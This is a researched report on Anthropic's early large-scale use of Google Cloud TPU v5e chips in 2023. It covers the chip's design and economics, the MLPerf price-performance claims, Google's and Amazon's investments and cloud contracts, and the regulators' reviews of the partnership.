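# Anthropic's early large-scale use of Google Cloud TPU v5e in 2023

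## Anthropic and Google Cloud before August 2023

In August 2023 Google introduced a lower-cost AI chip, the Cloud TPU v5e. On 8 November Google Cloud (2023) announced that Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude language models, was one of the first customers to deploy the chip at scale and was using it to run Claude for its users. The deployment is of interest mainly because in October 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs.

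### TPUs, GPUs and the cloud

A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, most of which is matrix multiplication. A network's parameters, or weights, are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices, and the chip computes an output by multiplying the input by one matrix after another. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the unit that does these multiplications, which in the second TPU generation was a square of 128 by 128 multipliers and adders. Numbers pass from neighbour to neighbour within the square, so the unit can perform 32,768 operations per clock cycle without fetching every number from memory each time.

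The main alternative to the TPU is the graphics processing unit (GPU), especially Nvidia's. Chip makers first built GPUs to draw computer graphics, and AI developers adopted them because graphics and AI both require many calculations in parallel. GPUs are more general than TPUs. A TPU has no graphics hardware, and Google's compiler plans in advance how data moves on the chip, whereas many other processors rely on automatic caches.

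Nvidia's chips and TPUs also use different software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which works only on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia counted four million CUDA developers in May 2023. Developers usually write TPU programs in a Google framework such as TensorFlow or JAX, and Google's XLA compiler compiles them. A lab with years of CUDA code therefore had a reason to stay with Nvidia even when a TPU was cheaper to rent.

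In 2023, a lab that wanted to use TPUs had to become a Google Cloud customer, because Google did not sell its data-centre TPUs. Nvidia, by contrast, sells its chips to anyone who can pay. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, noted that customers could use the AI chips of Google, Amazon and Microsoft only through those companies' own clouds. The restriction was a commercial choice, and Google later loosened it. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that part of Anthropic's new capacity would be Google-built TPUs supplied through the chip company Broadcom.

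### What training and inference ask of a chip

Training sets a model's parameters using large amounts of data. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat with the next batch. Each batch contains so much text that a chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many multiplications, so arithmetic speed limits how fast training runs. Training also needs fast links between chips, because each chip processes its own share of the data and all of them must combine their adjustments at every step before any can continue.

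Inference, or serving, means running the trained model to answer requests. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic again limits its speed. It then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rereading the model's weights from memory for each token. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), the chip performs only about two arithmetic operations per byte of weights in this second stage.

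A TPU v4, the newest TPU at the start of 2023, could do 275 trillion operations a second and read 1.2 trillion bytes a second, or about 229 operations for every byte. At only two operations per byte, over 99% of its arithmetic capacity would be idle. Operators recover some of this capacity by batching, which means answering many users together with one reading of the weights. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) ties the memory limit especially to small batches and quick responses.

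A hypothetical model with 50 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 100 gigabytes. The memory beside a TPU v4 chip holds about a third of that, so one copy of the model needs at least four chips. Each chip has to read 25 gigabytes per token, which takes about 21 milliseconds and limits a single user to at most about 48 tokens per second. Chips with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would not raise that limit. Serving more users requires more copies of the model, but the copies don't need to exchange data with each other. A company serving a chatbot therefore mostly needs memory capacity and memory speed at a good price, and it can do without the very large linked machines that training requires.

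High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor and holds a model's parameters and working data. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) is Google Cloud's service for scheduling and managing programs across many machines. For example, it can start many copies of a model and replace the ones that fail.

### The TPU line up to v4

Google announced the first TPU, which only ran inference, in May 2016 after using it internally. Jouppi and his colleagues at Google report that it delivered 30 times the performance per watt of contemporary GPUs on inference, but that its ordinary memory was a bottleneck. In 2017, Google switched to HBM for TPU v2, which raised memory bandwidth thirtyfold, and made the chip capable of training models.

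TPU v2 was also the first generation that Google assembled into pods. A pod is the largest group of TPUs connected by their own dedicated links, the inter-chip interconnect (ICI), and a slice is the part of a pod that one job uses. The training-chip figures below come from Jouppi and colleagues, except the operations per byte, which are the peak arithmetic rate divided by memory bandwidth.

| | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 |
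|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 |
| Peak arithmetic, trillion 16-bit operations per second | 46 | 123 | 275 |
| HBM per chip, GiB | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB per second | 700 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Operations possible per byte read | 66 | 137 | 229 |
| Chips in a pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

Between TPU v2 and v4, arithmetic throughput grew about sixfold, while memory bandwidth less than doubled. That makes sense for training chips, but it leaves more of each chip idle while a model generates text. Google also built a lighter version of v4 for inference, so it was already designing separate hardware for serving before v5e.

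TPU v4 also made it easier to rent out part of a pod. In a v2 or v3 pod, a job that needed 128 chips had to wait for 128 idle chips next to each other. In v4 pods, Google put optical switches between blocks of 64 chips, so its scheduler could run that job on any two free blocks in the pod.

Google first opened its cloud TPUs to outside customers on 12 February 2018, in a test programme. Feldman (2018), in *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*, called it the first time that a wide range of users could access a custom-built machine-learning chip. The board offered had four chips and 64 gigabytes of HBM. The trade magazine Electronic Design gave the price as $6.50 per TPU per hour and reported that Google aimed to draw software engineers away from Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and was also starting to compete with Nvidia. By the time Anthropic was founded, Google had been renting out TPUs for about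 three years.

### Anthropic as a customer, and Google's investment

Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in January 2021 with several OpenAI colleagues, including the lead engineer of the language model GPT-3. In the November 2023 announcement, Google said it had worked closely with Anthropic since 2021 and that the startup had "one of the largest Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) clusters in the industry". Google did not say which chips the cluster used or give its size or date. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic was a heavy user of Google's cloud by late 2023, but it does not show when Anthropic began using TPUs.

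The Financial Times reported in early February 2023 that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic in late 2022 for a stake of around 10%. According to MediaPost's *Google Partners With AI Company Anthropic, Reportedly Makes Financial Investment*, the newspaper also reported that Google had confirmed the sum. Anthropic had previously raised a little over $700 million, including $500 million from Alameda Research, the hedge fund of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Alameda, Anthropic's largest backer, filed for bankruptcy in 2022 and so could not have provided more money.

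The reported figures are not quite consistent. A 10% stake for $300 million implies that Anthropic was worth $3 billion. Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, repeated the 10% figure but also cited a New York Times report of a possible valuation of roughly $5 billion, at which $300 million would buy only 6%. The newspapers behind the two figures may have valued the company at different dates. The FTC staff quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Google had invested $550 million "earlier this year", meaning 2023, but did not explain whether this included the $300 million.

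The Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the arrangement, reported that Google's cloud division had made the investment and that Anthropic had to spend the money on computing from that division. If so, Google was paying for its stake partly in computing time. The first version of The Verge's *Google invested $300 million in AI firm founded by former OpenAI researchers* repeated the condition. On 4 February the editors withdrew it as incorrect and described the cloud agreement as a separate deal. The only source they gave for the correction was Anthropic's announcement that Google was its "preferred cloud provider", which does not show whether the investment carried the condition.

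Later evidence makes some link between the investment and the cloud commitment plausible. FTC staff obtained internal documents on three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic) and found that the AI developers had committed to spend a large part of their partner's investment on that partner's cloud. One cloud company had said publicly that the investment and the cloud commitment were separate and decided by separate teams, but the documents suggested that more than one of the companies saw them as linked. The staff removed names from most such findings, and their study ran to September 2024, by which time Google had invested far more than the original $300 million, so the report cannot establish what Anthropic signed in late 2022. Two separate contracts could also have formed one bargain, in which case The Verge's correction and the Financial Times's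 account would both be partly right.

Such a condition would probably not have added much to Anthropic's total spending, since a company training large language models was going to spend heavily on computing anyway and could use its other money for salaries. But it would have restricted Anthropic's choice of supplier.

### The February 2023 partnership

Anthropic and Google announced their partnership on 3 February 2023, and neither mentioned an investment. Google Cloud (2023) said that Anthropic had chosen it as "preferred cloud provider", that Claude already ran on Google Cloud, and that Anthropic's other systems would too. Google also wrote that it "intends to build large-scale, next-generation TPU and GPU clusters" and that Anthropic planned to use them to train and deploy its models.

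In its own, shorter statement, Anthropic called Google Cloud its cloud provider, without the word "preferred", and wrote that the partnership would let the two companies "co-develop AI computing systems". It also named both kinds of chip and said it would use them to train, scale and deploy its systems.

The companies were describing plans, and neither gave a number of chips, a date, a price or a TPU generation. In February 2023, "next-generation" most likely meant the successor to v4. The next TPU Google released was v5e, but neither company made that connection in the announcement. The plan also included GPUs from the beginning, so Anthropic had not committed to TPUs alone.

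The arrangement only partly resembled Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, though reporters compared the two. Microsoft had just agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, was its exclusive cloud provider, and was putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft products. Google had its own language models, and the Financial Times's sources described it as a technology supplier to Anthropic.

### What each side wanted by mid-2023

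Anthropic needed a lot of computing power, which was hard to get in 2023. FTC staff cited an April 2023 report in The Information that some AI developers were waiting months for servers with AI chips. The shortage affected Google's cloud as well as Amazon's and Microsoft's, so signing with Google did not guarantee faster access. Still, Google's self-designed chip offered a source of supply besides Nvidia's GPUs.

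Anthropic would also soon need more capacity for inference. It had released Claude in a limited test in January 2023 and planned to open it to a wider audience. Amodei described the purpose of the Google partnership as deploying "our AI systems to a larger set of people". It is fairly safe to infer that Anthropic was looking for cheap capacity. The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave AI developers discounted computing, in some cases at much better rates than certain advertised discounts. In 2025 Google said that Anthropic chose TPUs for their price-performance and efficiency and because it already had experience with them, though this is a supplier's account of a customer's motives, written two years later.

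Google's wish for more cloud business is better documented. The Financial Times described the investment as part of an effort to catch up with Microsoft, and reported that Google's cloud division was also courting other AI companies, such as Cohere. There is less evidence that Google specifically wanted a leading lab to use its chips. One cloud company in the FTC study saw its partnership as a way to keep a major AI developer from training its models solely on a competitor's chips. The FTC staff did not name the company, and it may not have been Google, since Amazon and Microsoft were also developing AI chips.

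Still, it is reasonable to infer that Google had the same interest. Its engineers had used TPUs for years, but outside developers mostly knew CUDA, and a well-known lab running its main product on TPUs would have been a strong advertisement to them. OpenAI, the best-known lab, was unavailable because Microsoft had reaffirmed in January 2023 that it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Anthropic was already a customer, and Google owned part of it.

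## The TPU v5e chip and Google's August 2023 launch

### The launch and Anthropic's endorsement

Google introduced TPU v5e on 29 August 2023 at its Cloud Next conference. The chip was in preview, so customers had to request access. In *Expanding our AI-optimized infrastructure portfolio*, Google executives Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2023) called it Google's most cost-efficient TPU so far. They also previewed Multislice, software for training one model across several TPU pods, and said that A3 machines, rented servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, would go on general sale in September.

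Anthropic appeared near the end of the post as an example of a customer that wanted a choice of chips. Tom Brown, a co-founder, said that GKE allowed the company to run "our GPU and TPU infrastructure at scale", and that A3 and TPU v5e with Multislice "will bring price-performance benefits for our workloads".

The first remark, in the present tense, shows that Anthropic was already running both GPUs and some generation of TPU by August 2023. The second is about the future and also covers the Nvidia machines, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit Brown expected from v5e. Anthropic gave no measurement, but two smaller customers in the same post did. AssemblyAI reported up to four times the performance per dollar of comparable products when running its speech recognition model, and Gridspace, another speech company, reported a fivefold increase in speed.

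Some trade publications claimed more than Brown had. Data Center Dynamics called Anthropic an early user of v5e and A3, and noted that it was also a vocal customer of Amazon's cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud debuts its most powerful, AI-optimized virtual machines yet* (2023) reported that Anthropic had been using both products to train and deploy its most advanced models. Brown had said only that Anthropic was working with Google Cloud to train, deploy and share models, without tying that work to the new chips. His statement is not evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on v5e, though the company may well have had early access to the chip.

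### Inside the chip

Patel and Kostovic (2023) explained in *TPUv5e*, an article for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, that the "e" stands for efficiency. They described v5e as the successor to the light inference version of v4, which Google had used heavily for its own services, rather than to the full-size v4.

According to Google Cloud's documentation, *TPU v5e*, each chip has one TensorCore, the processor that does the neural-network arithmetic. The TensorCore contains four matrix-multiply units, a vector unit for simpler operations on rows of numbers, and a scalar unit that issues instructions to the others. Each matrix unit is 128 by 128, the same size as in TPU v2. Together the four can do 65,536 multiplications and as many additions per clock cycle, so the chip's peak speed of 197 teraflops (trillion operations per second) implies a clock of about 1.5 billion cycles per second.

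That peak is for bf16, a format that stores each number in two bytes. The chip can also calculate in int8, which stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 in a single byte, and its peak doubles to 393 trillion operations per second. To use int8, developers have to quantize the model, which means rounding its weights to a much coarser scale. Quantization halves the memory a model needs but can make its answers worse.

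*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists the same peak speed for TPU v4 in bf16 and int8. At peak, a v5e chip is therefore about 28% slower than v4 in bf16 and about 43% faster in int8.

| | TPU v4 | TPU v5e |
|---|---|---|
| TensorCores per chip | 2 | 1 |
| Peak in bf16, trillion operations per second | 275 | 197 |
| Peak in int8, trillion operations per second | 275 | 393 |
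| HBM per chip, GB | 32 | 16 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB per second | 1,200 | about 820 |
| ICI links per chip | 6 | 4 |
| ICI bandwidth per chip, one way, GB per second | 270 | 200 |
| Chips in the largest pod | 4,096 | 256 |

Google's documentation lists the memory bandwidth as 800 GiB/s, or 859 GB/s. Patel and Kostovic give 819 GB/s and the textbook gives 810 GB/s, so Google probably used "GiB" imprecisely. The calculations below use 820 GB/s.

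At that bandwidth, v5e can do about 240 bf16 operations for every byte it reads, compared with 229 for v4, so it has slightly less memory bandwidth relative to its bf16 speed. This is a little surprising for a chip that Google sold partly for inference, since generating text depends far more on memory speed than on arithmetic. The chip is closer to a smaller v4, and its appeal for serving depends on the price Google charged to rent it.

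Each chip has four ICI links, and each link can carry 50 GB per second in each direction. Google's figure of 400 GB per second is the sum of 200 GB per second out of the chip and 200 GB per second in. The 256 chips of a pod form a 2D torus, a 16 by 16 grid in which every chip connects to its four neighbours and the chips on one edge connect to those on the opposite edge. These wraparound links let data reach any chip in the same row in at most 8 steps, compared with up to 15 in a plain grid.

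Several of these choices made the system cheaper to build. Patel and Kostovic pointed out that v5e has half as many memory stacks as the full-size chip of its generation. They thought that leaving out the optical switches used in v4 pods also saved a lot of money. They estimated that Nvidia's H100 drew about five times as much power as v5e. Customers could rent v5e in eight sizes, from one chip to a full pod.

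### Serving a 70-billion-parameter model

Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude, so the example here is a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters. TPU chips are connected to a host, an ordinary server that runs the customer's program and sends them data. A v5e host has eight chips with a combined 128 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In Google's documentation, eight chips is the limit for simple serving, and a model that spans several hosts also needs Sax, another Google system.

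In bf16, the model's weights take up 140 GB, which is too much for one host. The next slice size has 16 chips, so the customer has to rent twice as many. In int8, the weights take up 70 GB and fit on a single host with 58 GB to spare. Google later offered this arrangement. WWT's *High efficiency LLM serving on TPUs in Vertex AI Model Garden* includes tests of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, with int8 weights on eight v5e chips.

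To generate one token, each of the eight v5e chips has to read its share of the weights, 8.75 GB. At 820 GB per second this takes about 10.7 milliseconds, so a single user can receive at most about 94 tokens per second. Four v4 chips could also hold the int8 model, but each would have to read 17.5 GB, which takes about 14.6 milliseconds. The eight v5e chips would also be cheaper. At 2023 list prices they cost $9.60 per hour, compared with $12.88 for the four v4 chips.

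The spare 58 GB holds the working data of conversations in progress, mainly stored results for every token so far, which are used to generate the next one. The amount needed depends on the model's design. With the model dimensions in *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs* and two bytes per number, a 4,000-token conversation needs about 1.3 GB, so a host could handle roughly 44 at once. At each step, the chips read the weights once for all the conversations, along with each conversation's own data, and generate one token per conversation. When the memory is full, a step takes at least 20 milliseconds, so each user receives at most about 50 tokens per second.

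Real systems fall short of these limits. On the PyTorch blog, Google engineers reported running Llama 2 70B with int8 weights on 16 v5e chips at 17 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights accounts for only about 5 milliseconds of that, and the rest would include communication between chips and reading the conversation data. The engineers still described the model as memory bound and found that quantization let them serve larger batches.

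Software can waste much more than this. Pazienza and El Bani (2026), in *Using the Whole Slice*, ran the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 on eight v5e chips and found that by default only one chip did any work. When they gave each chip separate inputs, the slice processed 6.5 to 7.9 times as many inputs per second as one chip could. The list price of the slice is the same either way.

### Multislice

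Before Multislice, a training job could use only one slice, which on v4 meant at most 3,072 chips. The same limit would have capped a v5e job at one 256-chip pod, which has about the bf16 throughput of 183 v4 chips. That is very little for training a large language model, so Multislice mattered much more for v5e than for v4.

Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU Multislice Overview* describes how data moves between slices. In the usual arrangement, called data parallelism, every pod holds a complete copy of the model, divided among its chips. At each training step, every pod calculates adjustments from its own batch of text, with its chips exchanging intermediate results over ICI. Each chip then copies its part of the adjustments to its host, which sends them over the ordinary data-centre network to hosts in the other pods. The pods combine all the adjustments and apply the same result, so their copies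 of the model stay identical. Google's XLA compiler generates the code for the transfers between pods and schedules them to overlap with calculation where it can.

The pods exchange so little because the network between them is slow. A v5e pod has 32 hosts with 200 gigabits per second each, or 800 GB per second in total. That is about 3 GB per second for each chip, compared with 200 GB per second one way over ICI. For a model with 128 billion parameters, one set of adjustments at two bytes each is 256 GB, which takes a pod at least 0.32 seconds to send. That delay is tolerable in a training step that lasts several seconds. But tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications between chips, requires an exchange at every layer of the model, and Google advises developers never to use it between slices.

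*Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023) describes a November 2023 run on 50,944 v5e chips in 199 pods. This was Google's own demonstration, not an Anthropic job. Google's engineers trained models of 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion parameters using MaxText, the company's open-source training code, and measured speed, not the quality of a finished model. Google called it the largest job based on the number of chips used in publicly disclosed runs, but each v5e is a small chip.

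The best bf16 run on a single pod used 67% of the chips' peak arithmetic. The full cluster reached 5.32 billion billion operations per second in int8 training, about 27% of its int8 peak. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because int8 training still does some arithmetic in 16 bits, but there was clearly room for improvement. Anantharaman said Google was working on efficiency at large scale.

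Some problems, such as the time needed to restart a job, had little to do with the chips' speed. To restart a 128-billion-parameter job, each pod had to load 1.5 terabytes of saved data, which would have taken about 40 minutes with 199 pods reading from the same storage. The engineers changed the software so that one pod loads the data and passes it to the rest, which in principle takes 16 seconds. The demonstration is good evidence that customers could train large models on v5e, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic did.

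### How much of the saving came from price

At the launch, Google said v5e delivered up to twice the training performance per dollar of v4 and up to 2.5 times the inference performance per dollar. According to a Google post republished by AIPressRoom, the inference figure covered Llama 2, GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, and depended partly on int8 quantization.

Google soon replaced both numbers with results from MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests for AI systems. MLCommons (2023), the industry body behind the tests, listed Google among 19 organisations that submitted results to its November round. Porter and Wu (2023) reported the inference result first, in *Powering cost-efficient AI inference at scale with Cloud TPU v5e on GKE*. They put the gain at 2.7 times v4, using four chips and int8 weights to run GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Vahdat and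 Lohmeyer, in *Enabling next-generation AI workloads*, put the training gain at 2.3 times, using GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

They also gave list prices of $3.22 per chip-hour for v4 and $1.20 for v5e. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU v4 records fastest training times on five MLPerf 2.0 benchmarks* gave the same v4 price in 2022, so Google had not raised it to make v5e look better. A dollar therefore rented 2.68 times as many v5e chips as v4 chips. Dividing each claimed gain by 2.68 gives the speed of one v5e chip relative to one v4 chip.

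| | One v5e chip relative to one v4 chip | Per dollar at list price |
|---|---|---|
| Training, August claim | up to 0.75 | up to 2 |
| Inference, August claim | up to 0.93 | up to 2.5 |
| Training GPT-3 175B, MLPerf | 0.86 | 2.3 |
| Inference with GPT-J 6B, MLPerf | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Peak bf16 arithmetic | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| Peak int8 arithmetic | 1.43 | 3.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.68 | 1.8 |
| Memory capacity | 0.50 | 1.3 |

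Almost all of the gain came from the lower price. A v5e chip did about as much inference as a v4 chip and somewhat less training, and Google charged 37% as much for it. Google could presumably charge less because the chip was smaller and simpler. Customers who needed the fastest chip had no reason to switch from the v4.

Int8 also accounts for part of the 2.3-times gain. AIPressRoom's *Accurate Quantized Training (AQT) for TPU v5e*, another republished Google post, reports that each step of the GPT-3 test took 11.8 seconds in bf16 and 8.4 seconds in int8. If the 2.3 figure comes from the int8 run, as seems likely, a lab training in bf16 should have expected a gain of only about 1.6 times.

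The inference test is a poor guide to the cost of running a chatbot. GPT-J in int8 needs only 6 GB and would fit on a single v5e chip. The footnotes in AIPressRoom's *Efficiency per greenback of GPUs and TPUs for AI inference* (a garbled repost, in which "efficiency per greenback" was evidently "performance per dollar") also show that Google took its figure from MLPerf's offline test. In that test all the requests are available at the start, so the system can process them in large batches without keeping anyone waiting. Large batches make good use of v5e's fast int8 arithmetic. Small batches and quick replies are limited by memory speed, and for these the gain is probably closer to 1.8 times, judging by the hardware figures.

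Another weakness of the comparison is that Google measured v4's speed itself, and MLCommons did not verify the results. Performance per dollar is not an MLPerf metric, so Google calculated it separately by dividing performance by list price.

These figures all compare v5e with an older Google chip, but a lab like Anthropic could also rent Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and Kostovic compared v5e with Nvidia's GPUs in September 2023, using data from Google and from a startup running v5e. They looked at the cost of training GPT-3 and of serving Llama 65B, and concluded that v5e gave many outside customers a "massive cost advantage" for models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. They thought it would make economic sense for OpenAI to serve some models on v5e instead of on Microsoft's Nvidia GPUs, but doubted it would ever happen.

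Memory is one plausible reason for a limit around that size. In Google's demonstration, the saved training data took up 12 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 200-billion-parameter model needs 2.4 terabytes, more than half of the 4.1 terabytes in a v5e pod, before counting the intermediate results of training. A much larger model would not fit in one pod, so developers would have to split it across the slow network between pods.

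Large customers also rarely pay list price. The PyTorch blog post bases its serving costs on Google's rate for a three-year commitment. Its results, 42 tokens per second per chip and $0.0036 per thousand tokens, imply a price of about $0.54 per chip-hour, less than half the $1.20 that Google used in its comparisons.

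## The financial terms and the November 2023 deployment announcement

### Amazon's agreement in September

On 25 September 2023, less than a month after Google launched v5e with Anthropic's endorsement, Anthropic announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion in it for a minority stake. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, would become its "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads". In February, Google had announced that it was Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider". Meyer (2023), in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*, treated AWS's "primary" status as a sign that Amazon had displaced Google, though the two descriptions are compatible.

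Amazon also designs AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia. Amazon wrote that Anthropic would train and deploy its future models on these chips, while Anthropic wrote that it would use them "in addition to existing solutions", which allowed for continued use of TPUs and GPUs. Anthropic's description proved more accurate, since six weeks later Google announced that Claude was running on v5e.

Amazon initially invested $1.25 billion, much less than the headline figure, and had until the end of March 2024 to decide whether to add $2.75 billion. Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023) also reported that Google had known since the summer that Anthropic was looking for money but was reluctant to commit as much as Amazon did. Details of the AWS agreement still surprised some people inside Google, according to three people familiar with the matter.

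One of Bloomberg's sources said Anthropic ran mainly on its own servers and on machines rented from Google Cloud. If that is right, Amazon was describing a future move when it said Anthropic planned to run "the majority of its workloads on AWS".

### Google's $2 billion note

On 27 October the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had committed to invest $2 billion in Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources said that Google had invested $500 million upfront and would add $1.5 billion later. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the deal was a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares, usually at the borrower's next funding round. Amazon's first payment was also a convertible note.

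A convertible note let Google invest before anyone had agreed on Anthropic's valuation, which was hard to settle in late 2023. Anthropic had discussed $20 billion to $30 billion, which some investors thought too high, and the data company PitchBook had put it at about $5 billion earlier in the year. If the whole $2 billion converted at a valuation of $20 billion, Google would get 10% of the company. It would get under 7% at $30 billion and 40% at $5 billion. These figures are simplified, because notes often give the lender a discount or fix the share price in advance.

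Google may have taken almost two years to invest the later money. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quoted a New York Times report that, according to court filings, Google was due to invest another $750 million in September 2025 through a convertible note the companies had agreed in 2023. That is half of the outstanding $1.5 billion, so it may have been an instalment of the same commitment.

Reports differ on how much Google had invested before October. Bloomberg put it at $550 million. *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeated the Financial Times's February figure of $300 million for a 10% stake. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its 2024 review, *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, that Google had made "a series of acquisitions" of non-voting shares. This could explain the difference, but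 the CMA gave no dates and blacked out the sums.

Most likely, $300 million was Google's first purchase and $550 million was its total by October. Google may instead have invested both sums, for a total of $850 million. The FTC staff put Google's publicly reported investment at $2.55 billion, which is the $2 billion note plus $550 million, with no separate $300 million. This supports the first explanation only weakly, because the staff relied on a single Wall Street Journal article for that total.

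### The cloud contract

Before the October financing, Google had also signed a multi-year cloud agreement with Anthropic. One person told Bloomberg that it was larger than the $2 billion investment. FTC staff, citing a Wall Street Journal article of 3 November, described a commitment of at least $3 billion. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Anthropic to Use Google Chips in Expanded Partnership* (2023) reported more than $3 billion over four years, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. Neither company published the amount.

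The Google contract averages at least $750 million a year. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, which the Journal reported as $4 billion over five years, averages $800 million. So Anthropic had promised Google nearly as much per year as Amazon, its "primary" provider. Both sums are minimums, and Anthropic could have spent much more with either company.

### The release of 8 November

Google Cloud's release of 8 November covered AI safety as well as chips. It mentioned "important new collaborations on AI safety standards" in the subheading, but the text mostly listed things the companies were already doing. Both had attended the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the week before. Both also worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an initiative on AI safety measures, and with MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf tests.

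Google Cloud wrote that Anthropic was now using three of its security products. Chronicle Security Operations helps detect and respond to attacks, Security Command Center finds faulty settings in a customer's cloud systems, and Secure Enterprise Browsing protects access for employees and contractors. Anthropic also used Google's AlloyDB database for transactions and BigQuery for data analysis.

Google's release described the v5e deployment as both planned and under way. In the opening paragraph, Google wrote that Anthropic "will leverage" the chips for inference. Further down, it wrote that Anthropic "is now one of the first companies to deploy at scale" and that v5e "enables" it to serve Claude efficiently. The present tense is probably more accurate, because Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that TPUs were "starting to show gains for us already", though he gave no numbers and did not name a TPU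 generation. His statement in the release was about responsible AI development and did not mention the chip.

The phrase "one of the first" allows for other early users. Bloomberg named Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and AssemblyAI as other startups using the chips, and reported that Google used the technology for its own chatbot, Bard. "At scale" is vaguer and could mean a few hundred chips or tens of thousands, since a company can add serving capacity one eight-chip host at a time.

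Google also wrote that with Multislice, Anthropic "can scale its LLMs" (large language models) up to tens of thousands of connected chips. Google demonstrated this capability itself that month but did not claim that Anthropic had used it. The stated use of v5e was inference, which does not require Multislice.

The only performance figures in the release were MLPerf comparisons with TPU v4. They covered performance per dollar on other models, so they don't measure Claude's speed or cost. SiliconANGLE's *Google expands Anthropic partnership after Microsoft and Oracle detail AI collaboration* (2023) misreported the 2.3-fold gain in training performance per dollar as v5e being 2.3 times faster than its predecessor.

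Google left out most of what a reader would need to judge the size of the deployment:

- the number of chips
- the price Anthropic paid
- how long the arrangement would last
- whether it was exclusive in any way
- the share of Claude's traffic that ran on v5e

DeepLearning.AI wrote that Anthropic would "continue to run most of its processing on Amazon hardware". That claim is doubtful for 2023, given what Bloomberg's source said in October about Anthropic's servers. The CMA learned what share of its computing Anthropic bought from Amazon and from Google that year, but redacted the figures in its published decision.

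### Three separate arrangements

Press coverage often conflated the investment, the cloud contract and the chip deployment. DeepLearning.AI, for example, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to use Google's cloud "in return for" the $2 billion. Bloomberg reported the investment and the cloud contract as separate deals, with the contract signed first. The two may still have been linked in negotiation, but they were for different sums, with Google investing in Anthropic and Anthropic paying Google for cloud services.

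| | Who pays whom | Reported sum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Google pays Anthropic and receives shares or convertible notes | $2 billion, after an earlier $550 million | Unnamed people for the amounts; an Anthropic spokesperson for the October note's structure |
| Cloud contract | Anthropic pays Google for cloud services | More than $3 billion over four years | Unnamed people |
| v5e deployment | Anthropic pays Google, presumably under the cloud contract | None | Google's release and Amodei's remarks |

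The number of chips can't be calculated from the contract's value, because Anthropic almost certainly did not spend the whole commitment on v5e. The CMA found that the computing Google supplied also included chips from other companies, such as Nvidia, and SiliconANGLE noted that the contract covered services besides TPUs. If the full $750 million a year had gone to v5e, it would have rented about 71,000 chips around the clock at the list price of $1.20 per chip-hour, or about 159,000 at roughly $0.54, the three-year rate implied by Google's PyTorch figures.

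Google's release also mentioned a large Google Kubernetes Engine cluster, but Google did not connect it to v5e. SiliconANGLE suggested that the $3 billion contract "may" include the cluster.

### What the regulators published

The CMA was deciding whether the partnership counted as a merger under UK law. That depended on whether Google had gained at least "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control the law recognises. An investor can have this influence without owning most of the shares, for example through board seats or because the company depends on it for supplies or money.

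On 19 November 2024 the CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, its notes could convert only into non-voting shares, and it had no right to a board seat. It had a right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues, under a side letter first signed in October 2022. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests in practice. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact between them, most of it technical and related to carrying out the computing and distribution agreements.

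The CMA's decision added a detail missing from the November release. It described both the supply of computing and an agreement to sell access to Claude through Google's Vertex AI service as non-exclusive. The CMA also found that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on a single company. The CMA had evidence of the size and length of Anthropic's commitment to Google, but removed these details from the published text at the companies' request.

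The CMA found no material influence, so it had no jurisdiction to review the partnership further. Its decision is good evidence that Google did not control Anthropic, but the CMA did not rule on whether the deals were good for competition.

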